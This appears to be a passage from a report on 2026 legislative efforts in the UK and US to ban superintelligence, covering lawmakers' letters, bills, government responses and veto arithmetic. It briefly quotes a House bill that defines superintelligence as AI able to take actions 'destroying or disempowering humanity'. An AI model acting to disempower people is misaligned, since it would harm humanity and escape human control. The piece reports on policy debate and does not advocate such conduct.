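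The new attention hasn't yet produced a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to support Sobel's bill. The government said it wasn't the right approach, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but the bill is unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because bills from individual members rarely become law. The letter asked for much more than ControlAI's original statement had, so the tougher request kept at least some of the support.

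In Washington, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence on 23 and 24 September. The House version is more explicit than the British one. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that its definition of superintelligence includes AI that can take actions capable of "destroying or disempowering humanity". Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, had raised the war with Iran, energy use and the climate at the April roundtable.

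According to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, President Trump said that month that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was worried about losing to China. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin expects overriding a veto of any strong AI law to be very hard unless concern in Congress grows.
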